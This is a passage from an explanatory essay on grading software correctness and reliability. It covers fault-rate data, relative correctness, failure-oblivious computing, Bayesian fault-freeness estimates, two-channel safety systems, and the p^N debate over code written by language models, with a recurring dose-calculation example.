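The pattern hardly varied between products, with the rarest class holding between 31 and 34 per cent of the faults in each of the nine. But Adams could count only faults that somebody had reported. IBM heard of so many rare ones because a fault that one user meets every 5,000 years turns up about once a year among 5,000 users, and there were presumably rarer faults that nobody had met. The products are also mainframe software from around fifty years ago. *Software reliability* gives some independent support from a laboratory experiment. The experimenters ran software repeatedly on freshly generated inputs and found that the failure rates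 of individual errors varied widely. As they corrected one error after another, the logarithm of the failure rate fell along a nearly straight line. Each correction therefore cut the remaining rate by roughly the same factor, and the early corrections accounted for most of the reduction.

Hoare compares debugging to swatting mosquitoes. Swatting is hopeless against real mosquitoes, but it would work if some bit at once and the rest hardly ever bit, because a person could kill the vicious ones and live with the others. He offers this only as a conjecture about software. Adams's figures suggest that errors range gradually from vicious to gentle instead of falling into two separate groups, but the practical lesson is similar. Suppose users of a mature system report a hundred new errors a year, each so rare that it should not recur for 5,000 years. Hoare infers that the code contains about half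 a million such errors. Correcting each one as it appears would take a thousand years to reduce the error rate by a fifth, so he concludes that after a certain stage both customer and supplier are better off leaving them alone.

Correcting a fault can also introduce a new one. Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures Adams traced came from an earlier attempt to fix something else. If a programmer removes a fault that causes a failure every 5,000 years on average and introduces one that causes a failure every 5 years, the new fault causes failures a thousand times as often as the old one did, even though the program was incorrect both before and after. Hoare's advice also assumes that no attacker is looking for the rare faults.

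### How much harm failures do, and what the alternatives are

Adams's figures leave out harm, and the most frequent failures are not necessarily the most harmful. Hoare gives an example of a failure that is trivial in one system and disastrous in another. Telephone exchanges run programs that check the system's tables and reset any suspicious entry to a safe value. This has lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months, but it occasionally loses some data about a call, which telephone users don't notice. Hoare would not recommend the method for air traffic control, where the lost entry might represent an aircraft.

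Deaths from software were also far more concentrated than faults. Hoare cites Mackenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten, most of them from a couple of cases of wrong dose calculations in radiotherapy, even though nearly every large program at the time had faults. The count predates the overdoses in Panama and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but a strict definition of software error might exclude both because the requirements were at fault.

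Hoare's question matters most for the claim that people choose between imperfect options. In the 1970s it was reasonable to predict that unreliable components would limit how large software could grow. By 1996 telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code, updated thousands of times a year, and hardly any of it had been formally proved correct. Hoare attributes their reliability to strict management, severe testing, debugging and generous safety margins, along with ideas from research on proof that had shaped how people wrote programs. If society had insisted on correct programs, it would have gone without these exchanges, which made telephone service much more reliable.

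People also make mistakes without a program. Suppose nurses who use a printed dose table read the wrong row for one patient in 200, and a faulty program gives a similarly wrong dose to one in 2,000. The program is incorrect, but patients are safer with it. But the comparison has to include the people who work with the program. A blog post that borrows Hoare's title, *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020), points out that his paper uses "operator" only in the phrase "operator error", although operators help to keep imperfect systems running. If nurses catch most of the mistakes made with the table but trust whatever a screen shows them, the program's advantage could disappear.

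MacIver (2015), in *The economics of software correctness*, thinks NASA more or less achieves correct software, but with orders of magnitude more work than ordinary developers put in. He argues that for most products, either nobody would pay for that work or a competitor would release a faulty version two years earlier and take the market. AI has since made proofs cheaper, so correctness is no longer too expensive for some individual properties, but it still is for most whole systems.

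The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than it sounds. If one of the available programs is correct and its specification is right, a yes-or-no verdict is enough to identify it. The argument also doesn't refute Meyer's view that a program either works or is useless, because he allows a working program to have minor bugs, though not critical ones. And it shows only that people need grades, not how to assign them.

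### Being right on more inputs

This example uses four faulty versions of the dose program, whose specification sets the dose at 10 milligrams per kilogram of weight, up to a ceiling of 800 milligrams. For simplicity, the nurses can enter only whole kilograms from 3 to 200, which makes 198 possible inputs.

| Version | Weights it gets wrong | Number of wrong inputs | Worst dose |
|---|---|---|---|
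| A | 81 to 100 kg | 20 | 1,000 mg instead of 800 |
| B | 81 to 90 kg | 10 | 900 mg instead of 800 |
| C | 50 kg | 1 | 5,000 mg instead of 500 |
| D | 81 to 90 kg | 10 | 8,000 mg instead of 800 |

Version A is the original program with the mistaken 100. Version B beats it on any reasonable view, because it is right wherever A is right, and also from 91 to 100 kilograms. *Relative correctness* turns this observation into a definition, which Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues (2018), in *Programming Without Refinement*, set out for programs that always give the same result for the same input. A specification R lists the acceptable results for each input. The *competence domain* of a program P is the set of inputs for which it gives one of them:

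CD(P) = {s : R allows the result P gives for s}

Program P′ is *more-correct* than P if its competence domain, CD(P′), includes all of CD(P), and *strictly more-correct* if CD(P′) also includes other inputs. A program is correct in the ordinary sense when its competence domain includes every input the specification covers.

Their example is a specification that accepts any whole number from s² to s³ for an input s. A program that always returns 0 is right only for 0, and one that always returns 1 is right only for 1. A program that returns its input unchanged is right for both 0 and 1, so it is strictly more-correct than either. A program that is right only for 1 and 2 ranks neither above nor below the one that returns its input, because each succeeds on an input where the other fails. Squaring the input, cubing it and averaging the two results are all right for every input, so these three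 programs tie at the top although they give different answers.

Under this definition, a more-correct program is at least as reliable under every operational profile. If q(s) is the share of demands with input s, the program's probability of success is the sum of q(s) over its competence domain, and a larger domain adds terms to the sum and removes none. The converse also holds, because if P succeeds on some input where P′ fails, P is more reliable under a profile made up entirely of that input. Relative correctness is therefore the ranking that is possible without knowing anything about how people will use the program, which is also why it leaves so many pairs unranked. For example, Version C, which fails only at 50 kilograms, does not rank above or below any of the other three.

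Programmers can use the ranking to build software. Benabdelali and colleagues start from a program that simply aborts and improve it in steps, each strictly more-correct than the last. One example program counts letters, digits and other symbols in a text. Its first useful version works only on texts made up entirely of capital letters, and later versions add lowercase letters, then digits, then other symbols.

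Relative correctness also gives an exact meaning to "fault". In *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (2016), a piece of a program is a fault if replacing it with something else would make the program strictly more-correct. By this definition, counting faults can mislead. Suppose a programmer means to multiply a weight by ten but writes this:

```
x = weight + 1
dose = 10 * x
```

Either removing the "+ 1" or changing the second line to `10 * (x - 1)` would correct the program. Both lines are therefore faults, but once either is repaired, the other is no longer a fault. Under the paper's definitions, this program would have a *fault density* of 2 and a *fault depth* of 1, where depth is the number of repairs it needs.

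The definition does not depend on how wrong a wrong answer is. Versions B and D have the same competence domain, so they are equally correct, although B gives at most 100 milligrams too much and D can give ten times the proper dose. D is strictly more-correct than A, and more reliable on any ward that treats patients of 91 to 100 kilograms, but replacing A with D would be reckless. Ranking the versions by their number of wrong inputs is even worse, because it puts C first, with only one. To choose sensibly, the hospital has to know how many patients weigh 50 kilograms and what 5,000 milligrams would do to them.

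### Good enough for everyday use

In 2000, the computer scientist Mary Shaw proposed *sufficient correctness*, an idea that takes harm into account. A system is sufficiently correct if it is dependable enough for everyday use, where people will notice occasional misbehaviour and it will not be catastrophic. Shaw had worked on program verification and noticed that colleagues who insisted on provably correct software "cheerfully used computers that were anything but correct". In *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design*, Shaw (2024) recalls reports at the time that Windows 2000 had shipped with 63,000 "defects".

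How dependable software has to be varies with the consequences of a failure and with how likely a person is to notice the problem and deal with it. An automatic process that could cause a catastrophe needs assured correctness, but an app that lists film times does not. Shaw also argues that there are degrees between working and broken. She and her colleague Raz compare performance to height on an island, where the peak is ideal service, anything below the waterline is failure, and the water level depends on the application.

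This can rank applications by how much assurance they need, and it can rank the states a system passes through as its service gets worse. It is much less useful for choosing between two dose programs, since it has no formula for the height of the island or the level of the water. The chance that somebody notices an error can also change a ranking based on severity alone. A nurse would probably question version D's 8,000 milligrams but might well give version A's 950. If nurses caught every tenfold overdose, A could do more harm than D. But people can miss large errors too, as they did with the doubled treatment times in Panama.

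### Carrying on after an error

In *Obtaining and Reasoning About Good Enough Software* (2012), Martin Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT, also replaces the labels "correct" and "incorrect", calling systems "acceptable" or "unacceptable" instead. He sees no need to call an action an error unless it makes the system behave unacceptably. He had reached this view partly through an experiment with servers.

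Programs written in C can write past the end of a buffer, a block of memory with a fixed size. Attackers exploit this by sending too much data, so that the excess overwrites neighbouring memory with their own instructions. The usual protection is to check each memory access and stop the program at the first invalid one. In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004) built a compiler that adds code to keep the program running. When the program tries to write outside a buffer, the added code discards the value. When the program tries to read outside a buffer, the code makes up a value. The made-up values run through the small whole numbers, with extra zeros and ones, because a program may loop until it reads a particular value.

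They took widely used open-source servers and other programs with known memory errors and compared three versions of each. The versions built with an ordinary compiler were open to attack. Those built with a compiler that added checks and stopped at an error were safe but shut down, so users lost the service. The failure-oblivious versions resisted the attacks and went on serving legitimate users in every case. For example, the mail program Mutt converts folder names from one text encoding to another and leaves room for a name to double in length, but a name can grow to 7/3 of its original length. The ordinary version crashed on a name that grew too much, and the version with checks exited before showing the user anything. The failure-oblivious version cut the name short and so requested a folder that did not exist. The mail server returned an error message, which Mutt could handle, and the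 user could go on reading mail in other folders.

Rinard and colleagues attribute the success to short *error propagation distances*. A server deals with one request and moves on, so a mistake in one seldom affects the next. They expect the method to suit numerical programs less well. If the dose program read a patient's weight from outside a buffer, for example, it might get a 1 and return 10 milligrams with no sign of an error, which would be much more dangerous than a crash. The researchers also tested only programs they had picked for their known memory errors, so the experiment shows that such programs can survive many faults but provides little evidence about software in general.

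People who grade programs by their failures measure how much of a program's behaviour is right, not how close its code is to correct code. The set of inputs or share of demands that a program handles correctly is as well defined for a digital system as for any other. "Almost correct" therefore has a meaning for software, despite an old complaint that it has none because one changed bit in a digital system can change everything. Small changes to the code can have large effects. In the dose program, changing 80 to 100 affects 20 of the 198 weights, and changing `10 * weight` to `100 * weight` affects 78.

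Rinard adds that small changes to code are often less destructive than programmers believe. He and his colleagues deliberately put errors into programs, making loops run one time too many or too few, and used various techniques to keep the programs running. The results were often acceptable even when the errors visibly disrupted the run. He concludes that programs have *critical* regions, which must be close to perfect, and *forgiving* regions, which can tolerate a good deal of error. He suggests that programmers remember the small mistake that brought everything down because it was in a critical region, and that they may never notice mistakes in forgiving regions. Still, a grade applies only to one exact version of a program, because changing a single character can make the grade worthless.

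"Acceptable" is still a yes-or-no judgment, but with a different threshold. If the hospital accepts any dose within a quarter of the right one, versions A and B pass and C and D fail. If the limit is an eighth, A fails too. Someone has to choose the limit, and Rinard's definition includes no method for choosing it. For numerical programs he sometimes uses a more informative form, Pr(e > b) < p, which means that the probability of an error larger than b is below p. This combines the size of an error with its frequency, but it treats all errors larger than b alike, whether the patient gets twice the right dose or ten times.

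### A lower bound from an unfinished proof

Verification tools usually answer yes or no, so a proof that covers nine-tenths of the inputs counts as a failed proof. Lanzinger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Software Correctness by Combining Architecture Modeling and Formal Program Analysis*, present a method called QuAC that makes use of such partial results. Each part of a program has a contract, made up of a precondition and a postcondition. An error occurs when a part finishes without meeting its postcondition, or calls another part without meeting that part's precondition. A verifier works out a *coverage region* for each part, a set of inputs for which it has proved that the part causes no error. QuAC then takes an operational profile and computes the probability that a run of the whole program never leaves these regions. Since the program may also behave properly on inputs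 outside them, the result is a lower bound:

probability of staying inside the coverage regions ≤ probability of respecting every contract

Their small example simulates an electricity network. A wind turbine supplies three-quarters of the wind speed, rounded down, and shuts off at a speed of 9. Consumers then draw between 0 and 4 units, and the contract forbids the load on the network from falling below zero. If wind speeds from 5 to 9 and all five levels of demand are equally likely, there are 25 combinations. At speed 5 the turbine supplies 3 units, which is too little only for a demand of 4. At speed 9 it supplies nothing, so demands of 1, 2, 3 and 4 all cause errors. The other 20 combinations cause no error, and QuAC computes the probability of success as 4/5, which here is the exact value.

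A low bound can reflect either a bad program or a weak proof. If the verifier had proved nothing about the part that draws power, the bound for the same code would have been 0. Suppose someone has proved version A of the dose program correct only for weights up to 80 kilograms. On a ward where a fifth of the patients weigh between 81 and 100 kilograms and a twentieth weigh more, the bound is 0.75, although the program is right for 80 per cent of patients. Ranking two programs by their bounds can therefore place the worse one higher.

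Lanzinger and colleagues also tried a larger network with three kinds of generator, simulated over several cycles. The tools that compute exact probabilities ran out of memory, so the researchers used one that gives an interval with 80 per cent confidence. After seven cycles, the coverage probability was between 97.66 and 99.28 per cent under a profile in which all values of wind, sunshine and demand were equally likely. Changing only the profile, so that the values clustered around an average, raised it to 100 per cent. QuAC cannot yet handle loops or recursion without a fixed limit, which rules out much ordinary software.

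The method gives a broken contract in a logging routine the same weight as one in the part that controls the load, unless somebody leaves the logging routine out of the model. Lanzinger and colleagues suggest assigning a cost to errors in each part and computing an expected cost instead, but they don't do this.

### Does grading excuse careless work?

Cobb and Mills think low expectations are part of the trouble with software. When a bridge falls down, engineers hold a major investigation, but most people accept software failures as normal. If a hospital announces that one wrong dose in 10,000 is tolerable, its programmers might stop looking for errors once they reach that figure. Rinard and colleagues have a similar worry about their own compiler. In settings from factories to personal relationships, people tend to take less care when they know that something else will catch their mistakes.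 The researchers suggest banning failure-oblivious computing while a program is still in development.

MacIver replies that "buggy software is not a moral failing", because the price customers are willing to pay doesn't cover correctness. He thinks guilt has not made software better, but cheaper ways of finding bugs would. A well-run company keeps looking for bugs until finding the next one would cost it more than letting users find it. This works tolerably well when annoyed users take their money elsewhere, but badly for the dose program, because the patient who gets the overdose did not choose the software and the company may never hear of the overdose. Hoare observes that error rates in other industries have fallen dramatically when the cost of errors moved from the customer back to whoever made them. The objection is therefore strongest when the people who set the acceptable failure rate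 do not suffer the failures.

But a grade can also be very demanding. Cobb and Mills, who do not tolerate careless programming, recommend grading programs by how often they fail. In their method, programmers argue among themselves that each piece of code is correct, without running it. Separate testers then run the program on inputs drawn at random from expected use. Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's figures that such testing is more than 20 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as testing designed to exercise every path through the code. One research project of 12,000 lines had 36 failures in 989 of these tests and received a certified reliability of 0.9978. Cobb and Mills also propose what they call a modest goal for the profession, a system of 100,000 lines that would more often than not run for its whole working life without a failure.

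## The chance that a program is fault-free and the chance that it fails

A program can run for its whole working life without failing, either because it has no faults or because no demand triggers the faults it has. Proofs and code reviews are evidence that faults are absent, while testing on realistic demands shows how often a faulty program would fail. People who assess critical software have tended to rely on one kind of evidence or the other. In 1998 Bertolino and Strigini showed how to combine both in one equation.

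### The survival equation

Suppose a program will face T demands, and the outcome of one has no effect on the outcome of another. If the program is fault-free, it survives them all. If it is faulty, let q be its probability of failure per demand. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − q, through two with probability (1 − q)², and through all T with probability (1 − q)^T. Weighting the two cases by their own probabilities and adding them gives:

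P(no failure in T demands) = P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × (1 − q)^T

Any particular program either has faults or doesn't, but P(fault-free) can express how confident an assessor is that it has none. In *What Is Software Assurance?*, Rushby also interprets it as a frequency, the share of fault-free programs among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same job and checked equally hard. "Fault" can also be limited to faults that could cause a dangerous failure, and the equation then gives the chance that the program completes its working life without such a failure.

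Suppose a hospital must choose between two programs that calculate doses. After a thorough expert review, the hospital is 90 per cent confident that the first is fault-free, but if it is faulty, it fails on one demand in a thousand. The second certainly has faults, and long testing has shown that it fails on one demand in 10,000. Both are equally likely to fail on the next demand, since 0.1 × 0.001 is also one in 10,000. Over 60 demands, each has a 99.4 per cent chance of running without failure. Over 100,000 demands, the reviewed program still has a 90 per cent chance, while the tested program's chance is about one in 22,000.

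The factor (1 − q)^T shrinks towards zero as T grows, but P(fault-free) stays constant. Bertolino and Strigini calculate (1 − q)^T for three systems to show how much this matters. A nuclear plant's protection system receives two demands a year for 30 years. A flight-critical system is on 400 airliners that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years. A critical system is in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years.

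| Failure probability per demand, q | Nuclear plant: 60 demands | Airliner: 3.6 million flights | Car: 3 billion trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.94 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.994 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.9994 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99994 | 0.027 | about 0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.999994 | 0.698 | about 0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.9999994 | 0.965 | about 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.99999994 | 0.9964 | 0.05 |

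For the nuclear plant, a failure probability of one in a thousand gives a 94 per cent chance of 30 years without a failure. The airliner's requirement is much harder to meet. Under American rules, nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. If that means a chance below 10 per cent, a failure probability of one in ten million per flight is not good enough, because it leaves a 30 per cent chance of at least one failure. A 90 per cent probability that the system has no fault that could cause a catastrophic failure would meet the requirement on its own. For the car, even a failure probability of one in a billion per trip makes a failure somewhere in the fleet almost certain.

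Still, a high P(fault-free) does not show how bad the program is if it is faulty. Bertolino and Strigini cite two systems as warnings. The first Space Shuttle software had a fault that caused a failure in more than one start-up in a hundred, and the Ariane 5 guidance system had a fault that was certain to destroy the rocket. Both teams had aimed at very high reliability. A single realistic test would have exposed the Ariane fault, and 300 simulated start-ups would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of producing the Shuttle failure. Passing tests like these can show that software is not terrible, though it comes nowhere near showing that the software is good enough to fly.

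### Learning from demands without a failure

Each demand that passes without a failure is some evidence that the program has no faults. For the reviewed dose program, the hospital has 90 per cent confidence that it is fault-free, and q is 0.001 if it isn't. Among a thousand such programs, 900 would be fault-free and 100 would be faulty. After 3,000 demands, none of the fault-free programs would have failed, but only about five of the faulty ones would have avoided failure, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. A program that has completed 3,000 demands without a failure is therefore one of about 905, of which 900 are fault-free, so the hospital's confidence should rise from 90 to about 99.45 per cent.

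This calculation depends heavily on q, which the hospital would hardly know. The table shows the result of the same 3,000 demands for other values:

| If the program is faulty, it fails on | Confidence that it is fault-free | Chance of surviving 3,000 more demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.45% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 4,200 | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92.4% | 98.0% |
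| 1 in 100,000 | 90.3% | 99.7% |

A fault that causes a failure once in 100,000 demands would probably not have shown up in the first 3,000, so 3,000 demands without a failure barely raise confidence that the program is free of it. But such a rare fault is also unlikely to cause a failure in the next 3,000. A fault that causes a failure once in 100 demands would have shown up long ago. The worst prediction comes from a fault between these two, rare enough to have stayed hidden so far and common enough to cause trouble soon.

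Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, turn this observation into a method. In the usual Bayesian approach, an expert supplies a *prior distribution*, a description of how likely each possible value of q is before anyone has seen the program run. They doubt that experts can do this. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but a software expert sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the expert states only what he or she can defend, here the 90 per cent, and the analyst assumes whichever prior distribution consistent with that gives the worst prediction. For the dose program, that prediction is a 97.4 per cent chance of handling another 3,000 demands without failure.

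That figure holds even if q could have many values, each with its own probability. Let x be the chance that a faulty program survives 3,000 demands. Its chance of surviving 6,000 is then x². The average of several squares is never less than the square of the average, so a mixture of possible values of x always gives at least as good a prediction as a single value with the same average. The worst case is therefore a single value, and anyone can find it by minimising

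(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

The minimum is at x ≈ 0.487, which corresponds to one failure in about 4,200 demands. The guarantee weakens as the hospital considers more future demands. It is 99.6 per cent for the next 300, 97.4 per cent for the next 3,000 and 92.7 per cent for the next 30,000, and it approaches the original 90 per cent as the number increases further.

Which fault is the worst case depends on the question being asked. The fault that gives the program the lowest chance of surviving 3,000 more demands leaves 94.9 per cent confidence that the program is fault-free. This is not a cautious estimate of that confidence, because a much rarer fault would leave it barely above 90 per cent.

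A prior distribution can also look cautious but lead to an optimistic prediction. An assessor who knows nothing about q might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so that a faulty program would fail on half of all demands on average. This is very pessimistic before the first demand, but most programs that bad would fail almost at once, so a short run without failures seems to rule them out. After 3,000 demands without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 3,000 is about 0.002 per cent under this prior, compared with 2.6 per cent in the worst case. The assessor has no evidence for the assumption that removes more than 99.9 per cent of the apparent risk.

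A single failure reduces the probability that the program is fault-free to zero, however high it was. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage because it matches what people do. When a supposedly flawless product fails, they usually take it out of service and repair it, which makes it a new product that needs a new prior. Otherwise they have to show that something other than a design fault caused the failure, or that the fault is rare enough to accept. The hospital could not record one failure in 3,001 demands and continue with 99 per cent confidence.

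All this assumes that demands are independent. They are not if the program carries something, such as a counter, over from one run to the next. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to such cases by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another.

### What extra assurance work achieves

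DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for software, requires more checking where a failure would do more harm. It has 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical software, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Most of them concern the requirements, the design, the code and how each follows from the one before. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) ask what the extra work achieves, since nobody expects to find faults by that stage, and finding some would cast serious doubt on how the developers had worked.

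Rushby and his co-authors propose that more checking makes people more confident that the software has no faults of the relevant severity, rather than lowering the failure rate by leaving fewer faults. In the survival equation, more checking raises P(fault-free) and leaves q unchanged. The number of objectives at each level gives their proposal some support. According to Rushby, the acceptable failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour at Level B and 10⁻⁹ at Level A, which has two more objectives. It would be strange if those two made failures a hundred times rarer, but they could well make an assessor somewhat more confident.

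The proposal also has to explain how anyone can certify an aircraft after about a thousand test flights when the type may go on to make a hundred million. Rushby and colleagues answer that certifiers at first need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for the next six, with a larger fleet, so the passengers on the early flights still provide some of the evidence. Suppose assessors are 90 per cent confident that the software is fault-free, and the number of flights doubles at each stage. In the worst case, each stage has a 2.6 per cent chance of a failure. The total risk can't exceed 10 per cent, because only faulty software can fail. It takes about 16 doublings to get from 1,000 flights to the 62 million that the Airbus A320 family had made by 2014. Adding the worst-case risks for those stages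 gives over 40 per cent, which overstates the total because no single value of q is the worst for every stage.

The probability of failure on the next demand is P(faulty) × q, where q is the probability that a faulty program fails on that demand. According to Rushby, nuclear regulators have traditionally assumed that the software is faulty and relied on enough tests to show that q is below one in 10,000. If they accepted evidence that the chance of a fault was only 10 per cent, they would need to show only that q is below one in 1,000 for the same overall probability.

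Rushby offers two interpretations of aviation's record up to 2011. In the first, the absence of crashes due to software suggests that the standard reduces the chance of a fault to below one in a billion. In the second, several incidents short of a crash suggest a real failure rate of around 10⁻⁷. Testing might then be keeping q below 10⁻³, although nobody officially counts this contribution, and the standard would only need to reduce the chance of a fault to one in 10,000. Rushby does not know which is true, but the second seems much more likely, since nobody has written anything like a billion certified programs from which to learn a frequency that low. The record also predates the 737 MAX crashes, whose software was faulty because its requirements were wrong.

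Bertolino and Strigini find a figure like 90 per cent plausible for a very simple program that people have checked with great effort, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. They also find it plausible for a single kind of failure that a proof has ruled out. For anything else they would want statistics, such as how many similar programs from the same company turned out to have faults. In 1998 they complained that nobody was collecting them, and fifteen years later Strigini and Povyakalo still found little general evidence of this kind. Even with such statistics, nobody can be certain that an old program was fault-free, however long it ran. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating such programs as "quasi-fault-free", with a failure probability very close to zero. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* develops the use of experience with similar earlier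 systems.

Proofs also need an estimated chance of error. Rushby estimates a chance of about one in 1,000 that somebody wrote the formal statements wrongly, a similar chance that the proof missed some part of the real system, and one in 10,000 that the proof checker accepted a false theorem. In his experience, wrong formal statements are the main source of error. He concludes that the chance of a fault could be about one in 1,000, though his three figures add up to 2.1 in 1,000. He asks why the estimates should be 10⁻³ and not 10⁻² or 10⁻⁴, and has no firm answer. Even so, estimating these chances is better than demanding certainty. If the formal statements have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, there is little point in spending a lot of money to reduce the chance of an error in the proof checker to one in a billion.

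### A simple channel beside a complex one

Many safety systems have two *channels*, separate subsystems that can each do the essential job. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant, the primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought that much software could plausibly be called fault-free. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either can shut down the reactor, so protection fails only if both systems fail.

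Two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 can fail together more often than one time in a million, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands. That is one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate found by multiplying their overall failure rates. Experiments, including one by Knight and Leveson, confirm that separately written programs do not fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check for the same problem in versions written by language models.

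Littlewood and Rushby found a multiplication that does work. Let A be the complex channel and B one so simple that it may be fault-free. Then:

P(both channels fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is faulty)

The proof starts from the fact that both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is faulty. If we cautiously assume that a faulty B fails every time A does, the system fails in exactly those cases. Whether B has a fault doesn't depend on how hard a particular demand is. Provided the probabilities that A fails and that B is faulty are known, learning that A has failed on a demand therefore doesn't change the probability that B is faulty, and we can multiply the two. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and the chance that B is faulty is one in 100, the chance that the system fails on a demand is at most one in 100,000.

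Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and a reason to doubt one can also be a reason to doubt the other. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood what the plant needed, the designers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that both channels share some mistake, and assume that the system always fails if they do. The bound becomes C plus the product. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common causes. In the example, C contributes as much as the product, so further work to prove B fault-free could at best halve the bound.

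The dose program and its infusion pump can serve as two channels if the failure in question is a dose above 800 milligrams. The pump checks its limit with a single comparison, so the check quite plausibly has no faults. But C should include the possibility that the requirements set a ceiling of 800 milligrams for a drug that needs 600, because then both the program and the pump would let an overdose through.

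A second channel can also act when it shouldn't. Rushby mentions an Airbus A300 whose cockpit displays rebooted in 1997 while the pilots were recovering from a spin. He also mentions an Airbus A340 whose monitor failed to act in a fuel emergency in 2005. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to unwanted actions, and *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends it to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

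### A thousand modules that are each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct

Small doubts about each part of a large program can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Dijkstra (1970) writes in *Notes on Structured Programming* that if each of N components has probability p of being correct, the chance that the whole program is correct is "something like" p^N. Meyer revived the argument in 2025 against code written by language models. If a program has a thousand modules and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, the chance that all are correct is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. With 5,000 modules, it is below 1 per cent.

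The arithmetic is right, but 37 per cent is the chance that the program has no faults, not the chance that it works when somebody uses it. Suppose each faulty module makes the program fail on one demand in a million. On average, one of the thousand modules is faulty, so the program fails on about one demand in a million, even though it is more likely than not to contain a fault.

Applied module by module with these figures, the survival equation gives the program a 99.994 per cent chance of running without a failure over the nuclear plant's 60 demands. Over the airliner's 3.6 million flights, the chance is 37.8 per cent, only one percentage point above p^N. The chance therefore approaches Dijkstra's number, p^N, only after very long use, when almost any fault would have caused a failure. That number is a serious concern for the maker of an airliner or a car, but much less so for a hospital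 with a few thousand patients.

The p^N calculation does not support Meyer's view that a program which doesn't work is useless, unless "working" means having no faults at all. At the error rates Hoare reported for professional code, a thousand modules of a hundred lines each would contain at least a hundred errors, and p^N would be practically zero. Telephone exchanges ran far larger programs and worked well. Meyer could answer that only critical bugs count. The 37 per cent would then be the chance of having no critical bugs, which is alarming, but how soon a critical bug does harm still depends on how often real use triggers it.

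The formula also assumes, as Meyer mentions in passing, that the modules are correct or faulty independently of each other. Without this assumption, if each module has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all thousand are correct could be anywhere from zero to 99.9 per cent. It would be zero if every program had exactly one faulty module, and 99.9 per cent if the only possible fault were a misunderstanding that affected every module. *The reliability problem in a nutshell*, a web page about Dijkstra's argument, gives p^N as an upper limit, which is wrong when faults cluster in this way.

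Faults probably cluster when one team or one language model writes everything, because the same misreading of a requirement can turn up in many places. This raises the chance that all the modules are correct above p^N. But clustering is bad for backup systems in which one version checks another, because a misunderstanding that affects both versions leaves nothing to catch the failure.

Dijkstra had a better argument for correctness that needs no probabilities. His university's computer could multiply two 27-bit numbers, and trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know beforehand which ones, so all of them had to be right. Programmers also want to write "the product" without thinking about particular numbers, which they can do only if every multiplication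 is right. Correct parts let people reason about a program too large to examine case by case, even if most of the possible cases never come up.

In a 2026 reply to Meyer, Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez agrees that AI and formal verification belong together, but in the abstract he calls three of Meyer's premises mathematically defective. One is independence, which he considers incompatible with how people build and protect real systems. He would replace it with a model in which failures are correlated and the system is designed to contain them. Another is that language models unavoidably hallucinate. He argues that if a system releases only code that a verifier has accepted, the rate of hallucination is zero relative to the verifier's logic. This is true, but the logic includes the specification, which may be wrong. Sepulveda-Jimenez himself notes that the same kind of model may write both the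 specification and the code, and make the same mistake in both. This happened in Wang and colleagues' experiment, when models copied a program's error into its specification.

The remaining objection is to Meyer's division of programs into those that work and those that are useless, which Sepulveda-Jimenez argues confuses being right on every input with being reliable on the inputs that occur. He argues that most business software is "almost correct" in a meaningful sense, and proposes *ε-correctness*, which extends Hoare's logic to reliability. The natural definition in terms of a Hoare triple is that a program is ε-correct if it has at most an ε chance of breaking the postcondition, given inputs that meet the precondition and occur as often as they do in real use. By this definition, the original dose program is 0.2-correct on the adult ward and 0.001-correct on the children's ward.

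Under this definition, small failure probabilities accumulate less than p^N might suggest. If A violates its postcondition with probability at most ε₁, and B violates its own with probability at most ε₂ on the values it receives from A, then running A followed by B fails with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂, even if the failures are not independent. A thousand modules run in sequence, each failing on at most one demand in a million, will together fail on at most one in a thousand. But each ε holds only for one operational profile and does not measure how much harm a wrong answer does.

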